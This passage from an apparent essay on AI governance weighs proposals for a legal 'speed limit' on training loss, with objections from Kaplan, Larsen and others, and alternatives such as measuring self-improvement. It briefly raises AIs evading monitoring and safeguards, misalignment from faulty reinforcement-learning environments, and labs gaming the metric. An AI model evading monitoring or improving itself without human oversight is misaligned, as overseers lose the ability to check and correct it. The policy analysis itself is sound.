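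His figures show that this is a serious problem. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, compared to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 127, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

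Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make AIs' goals worse while holding back one measure of their ability, just as the added safeguard in the example of the careless designers makes the original fault more common.

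Laboratories could also cheat. Kaplan thinks they could change their training to worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a laboratory could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its score would understate its ability. They still think the limit would be good, and easier to enforce than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, although less good than other ways to slow development.

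Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Davidmanheim thinks a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. The company therefore has its own reason to dislike this measure. But Kaplan compares OpenAI's models only with each other, so differences between the companies can't explain the results.

He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to partial reliance, because a safeguard stops working when an AI can evade it, whatever the AI's general intelligence. Measuring the effect on AI research would show whether AIs were close to improving themselves without people, which Kaplan says must not happen while alignment is so uncertain.

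Others with very different views on a ban also want to restrict self-improvement. Reason reports that Casar has called a narrower ban, on self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. Restricting self-improvement would directly address the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky told designers to assume. If it worked, people would have longer to test each new AI, and temporary constraints would be more useful.

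Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Amodei would give outside evaluators the same access to a company that its employees have, which would help with the checking. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei relies too much on competent management to make the risks acceptable, and considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Evaluators could discover that a company had passed a limit, but the company would still decide what to do about it unless a government could make it stop.
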